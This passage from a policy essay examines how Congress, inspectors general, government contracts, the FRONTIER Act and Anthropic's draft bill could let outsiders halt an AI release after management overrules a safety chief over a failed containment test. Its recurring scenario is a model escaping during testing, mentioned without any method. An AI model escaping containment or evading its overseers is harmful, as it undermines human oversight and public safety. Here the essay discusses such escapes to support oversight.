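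A better rule would always let the evaluator disclose a dispute, even if the technical details stayed confidential. The evaluator could publish that a model had failed a containment test, that the safety chief had recommended a delay and that management had overruled her. This wouldn't help a competitor train a better model or show an attacker how the escape worked. Customers, employees and politicians could demand an explanation before the release, though they still couldn't judge whether the test was realistic unless someone saw the logs. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should subpoena the evidence Anthropic had redacted, which neither an evaluator nor its readers can do.

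## Congress itself, and federal proposals to create a second principal

Congress could subpoena the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report. A committee may demand records from almost any company if they bear on a subject Congress could legislate about, and AI is plainly such a subject. But Congress's power over a federal agency comes largely from setting its budget and, in the Senate, confirming its leaders. Congress does neither for an AI company, so a committee that read the safety chief's report could embarrass the company's chief executive far more easily than it could stop him.

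### Subpoenas and hearings

Congress has more power to demand information from companies than from agencies. A President can claim executive privilege to keep his officials' communications secret, but a company can't. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private company, under a law that excludes most demands on executive branch officials.

The Senate used that law against Backpage, a classified advertising website that it suspected of helping sex traffickers. A subcommittee subpoenaed documents from the chief executive in October 2015, and he refused to hand them over. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The documents showed that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of child prostitution, and in 2018 Congress passed a law against such websites. The subpoena worked, but the court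 order came ten months after it, which would be too late for the safety chief, who has three weeks.

Congress can't order a company to hold back a model without passing a law. It also couldn't pass a law that let a committee veto releases one by one, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill in both chambers and sending it to the President.

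A committee could move faster by asking the company directly. If the safety chief sent her report to a Senate committee chairman, he could write to the chief executive the next day and hold a hearing after a week's public notice, or sooner in an emergency. The chief executive might accept a month's delay to avoid explaining under oath why he dismissed a failed containment test.

She would first have to find a committee chairman who wanted to hold the hearing. Companies can influence elections in ways an agency head can't. In August 2025, investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. A senator deciding whether to take up her complaint would know about both.

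### What warnings to the Senate have produced

Letters from senators have sometimes brought quick answers. In July 2024, after a newspaper reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests for a new model, five senators asked the company whether it would let the government test its next model before release. Within about ten days, Altman said OpenAI was arranging to give the American safety institute early access. The company was already negotiating that agreement, so the senators deserve only part of the credit.

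That September, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of the company's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced systems. Helen Toner testified at the same hearing. Eight months later, Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties, but it has not become law.

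Senators have acted faster on harm to children. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta deleted the passage after the reporter asked about it, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the report. In September, OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers hours before parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified to his subcommittee. By the end of October, Hawley and a Democratic colleague had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

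The companies responded quickly when the problem was already public, understandable to voters and fairly cheap to fix. Voters can't know about or understand a failed containment test until somebody discloses it, and delaying a major release is expensive.

Legislators sometimes act before anyone has been harmed, however. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. LawAI reports that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who eventually joined him, said she was motivated by the announcement of the Mythos model's cyber capabilities. But Anthropic made that announcement itself, whereas the safety chief's employer is trying to keep its test result private.

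### An inspector general inside a corporation

Amtrak, the American passenger railway, shows that a corporation can have a statutory inspector general. Federal law describes Amtrak as a for-profit company and not a government agency, but the President nominates most of its directors and it depends on federal grants. In 1988 Congress gave it an inspector general, who reports to both Congress and Amtrak's board. The board appoints the inspector general and needs a two-thirds vote to remove one.

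His office examines safety as well as spending. In 2012 it reported that Amtrak employees in safety-sensitive jobs were failing drug and alcohol tests more often than the industry average, and that managers weren't doing enough about it. An AI company's inspector general could similarly report an overruled containment test to Congress.

Congress had to defend the arrangement. In June 2009 Amtrak's longtime inspector general, Fred Weiderhold, retired suddenly on the day he presented a law firm's report that managers had interfered with his office's independence. Grassley investigated, and in the next funding law Congress gave the office its own appropriation, so its money no longer had to pass through Amtrak.

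A 1997 law makes the bargain explicit for Amtrak, which will leave the Inspector General Act after its first full year without a federal subsidy. Amtrak has never had such a year, and the 2021 infrastructure law alone gave it $22 billion. Anthropic raised so much from its share sale that Congress would have trouble offering it a subsidy too large to turn down.

### Following the bank rescue money

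In October 2008, Congress authorised the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on rescuing the financial system. The same law created a special inspector general, a temporary watchdog who oversees a particular programme or sum of money rather than one agency. Banks that took the money remained private companies, but the inspector general could investigate them.

The first holder of the post, Neil Barofsky, asked more than 300 banks how they had used their share, after the Treasury declined to make them report it. Most said they had used it to keep lending, and some said they had built up reserves or bought other companies. His office also helped investigate Colonial Bank, which had applied for $553 million while a huge mortgage fraud was inflating its assets. The Treasury never paid the money, and a court later sentenced the head of the mortgage company behind the fraud to 30 years in prison.

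Barofsky could expose misconduct and help prosecutors, but he couldn't tell a bank how to run itself. Banks could also reduce the government's influence over them by paying the money back. Ten of the largest repaid $68 billion in June 2009, partly to escape limits on executives' pay.

The office closed in 2024. The Congressional Research Service says no special inspectors general are now operating, but notes that Congress may create more. A special inspector general for AI could follow federal money into the companies. Investigating a danger unrelated to that money would require much broader powers than Barofsky had.

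### What government contracts could buy

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. $200 million is a third of one per cent of $60 billion, the invented figure used earlier for a company's annual revenue. A company that size could give up such a contract to protect a release worth $30 billion to its shareholders.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes how Anthropic put government business at risk by refusing some military uses of its models, and went to court when the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Investors still bought its shares in November 2026. The dispute shows that officials can use contracts to demand fewer restrictions on a model as easily as they can demand more safety.

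Still, a federal contract could help the safety chief personally. Federal law protects contractors' employees who tell Congress, GAO or an agency's inspector general about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If her company sells to a federal department, that department's inspector general could receive her report, although the company might argue that a model still in testing has nothing to do with the contract.

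Many contractors must also tell the agency's inspector general if they find credible evidence of fraud or bribery connected with a contract. Agencies could add a similar duty to disclose any containment failure on which management has overruled its safety staff. This would give the report a second recipient without creating a new regulator, but only at companies that wanted the contracts. The inspector general could then inform Congress, and the agency could cancel the contract, but neither could stop the company from selling the model to other customers.

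### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, would go much further. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive developers' reports of critical safety incidents and license independent verification organisations.

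The bill would require very large developers to hire a licensed verifier. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines these as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, so it could find the safety chief's report without her having to send it.

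If the verifier concluded that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and he could renew the final order only with a fresh finding. Before a suspension, the company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

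If the verifier took a week to reach its conclusion and all 72 hours to refer it, the Secretary would still have 11 days before the release. The fine for defying his order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation would take at least 3,000 days to cost $30 billion. The threat of prosecution for wilful violations would therefore matter more to the chief executive than the fine.

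The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also covers more containment failures than California's law, because it makes "loss of control" of a model reportable even if it injures no one. The company could still argue that it never lost control of a model that escaped only during a test.

Verifiers would have some reason to be frank. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But as LawAI points out, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Under the bill, GAO would report every year on whether verifiers are independent enough.

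Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power. The sponsors' summary mentions no duty to tell Congress about referrals on which he took no action. By contrast, an inspector general's report reaches Congress even if the agency head ignores it. A requirement to send each referral to the relevant committees, with the Secretary's reasons if he did nothing, would fill this gap. State attorneys general who opted in would receive some reports and referrals, but the Secretary would hold the emergency power.

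The June draft of the bill barred companies from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The July summary has no such section. The safety chief could still talk to the verifier, but another law would have to protect her from retaliation.

### Anthropic's draft and the role of a judge

On 16 October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that it was an attempt to turn Anthropic's policy ideas into legislative language. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text with some of the penalties left blank.

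Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers every 180 days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The department would then have to ask a federal court in Washington to block the model, initially for 45 days, and no other agency could suspend it.

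According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators would certify themselves instead of obtaining a licence. Hashim did consider the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

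Cimino defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse. He accepted that the standard of proof mustn't be so high that the government never uses that power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible.

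Some invented figures illustrate the difference between them. Suppose a Secretary would try to stop a truly dangerous model half the time, and a judge would agree in 60 per cent of those cases. Requiring the judge's approval lowers the chance of stopping the model from 0.5 to 0.3. In the earlier example, releasing the model left society $70 billion worse off in expectation, so this reduction has an expected cost of 0.2 × $70 billion = $14 billion.

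Now suppose the Secretary would try to block a safe model for political reasons 20 per cent of the time, and a judge would let him do so in only a tenth of those cases. Requiring the judge's approval first would lower the chance of a wrongful halt from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, an expected saving of $180 million if a halt costs $1 billion. On these figures the Secretary should be able to act first, unless abuse does far more damage than delaying a product. Anthropic's case for a judge is strongest if a President could use the threat of a halt to control the company.

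### Principles, protection and promises

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed an early outline for stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI-driven AI research, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. The embedded evaluators would be the most likely to hear about the safety chief's test. The law Congress wrote would determine whether they could do more than report it.

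The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not change who has the power to stop a model, but it would make approaching those people safer. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The safety chief could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, any member of Congress or her own superiors. If the company punished her, she could complain to the Labor Department and, if it hadn't decided within 180 days, go to court. A court could reinstate her and award her twice her lost pay.

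The White House accord of September 2026 relies on the companies themselves. It calls for four layers of oversight, and the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". If companies honour the accord, more warnings should reach their directors, but it gives no outside body the power to act on them.

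| Proposal | Who would receive a warning | What they could order | Who could remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary and the Commerce Secretary | Suspension for 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | The President, for the Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department | Nothing without a court, which could suspend a model for 45 days at first | The President, for the Secretary; Congress, by impeachment, for a judge |
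| Amodei's principles | Embedded evaluators | Depends on the eventual law | Depends on the eventual law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Congress, regulators, the Attorney General or company superiors | Nothing new | Voters, for members of Congress |
| White House accord | The company's auditors and directors | Whatever the company's own rules allow | The company or its shareholders |

### Politics, secrecy and delay

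Both bills that could stop a model depend on a Commerce Secretary whom the President can dismiss. Enforcement might therefore change with each President, from shutting down models on weak evidence to ignoring referrals. Congress once addressed such worries by creating commissions whose members served fixed terms, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* a President may be able to remove those members too.

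GAO offers a partial solution. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress, not the President, can remove him. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so GAO couldn't suspend a model. But it could receive every referral at the same time as the Secretary, hire engineers who have run containment tests, and tell congressional committees whether the Secretary's reasons for not acting made sense.

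Sending such material to Congress creates security risks. A report on how a model escaped could help an attacker or a competitor, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they reveal in debate. Congress could limit the report to a few members, as it does with some intelligence operations, but too much secrecy can leave them unable to judge what they read. In 2003 the administration briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret surveillance programme and barred him from consulting his staff. He wrote to the Vice President that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't fully evaluate the programme. Members reading the safety chief's report would need at least a few engineers with security clearances to help them.

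Congress is also slow to legislate. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer but had not reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

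The usual reply, that Congress needs to pass a law only once and officials can then act within days, is persuasive if the law lets them adapt to new technology. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to act again. Anthropic's draft starts at 10²⁵ operations, but Hashim notes that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

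### Government control of a powerful technology

A government that can halt a company's most valuable product could use that power to press the company to help with surveillance, drop a lawsuit or favour the President's allies. It may never have to order a halt, because the chief executive knows how much one would harm the company. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry, and the danger grows as governments rely on AI for policing and war.

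The FRONTIER Act also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A verifier might therefore have no duty to refer a danger that arose from the government's lawful use of a model, even if the safety staff thought it was serious.

Defenders of a halt power can reply that the government already has a cruder version of it, as Lutnick's order against Fable 5 showed. The FRONTIER Act would require each order to include a stated basis and conditions for lifting it. A company could seek an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill. But they could still cite other grounds, such as export controls, so Congress would have to bar that too to prevent another order like the one against Fable 5.

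Congress could also separate the power to stop a model from the power to use it. A law could let the Secretary suspend a release for a limited time but bar him from taking the model, changing it or demanding access for other agencies as a condition of lifting the order. Congress and GAO would see the verifier's evidence and any conditions the Secretary attached. This would make an improper demand harder to hide, though members of the President's party might still ignore it.

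Resolving the safety chief's dispute would require only a narrow power of this kind, enough to hold one model for a few weeks while independent engineers repeated one test. That would give a President far less leverage than a general power to decide which AI systems companies may build. It would also do little about a danger that takes years to develop. Amodei's limits on the pace of AI research are meant for that kind of danger, but they would require a government with much more lasting control.
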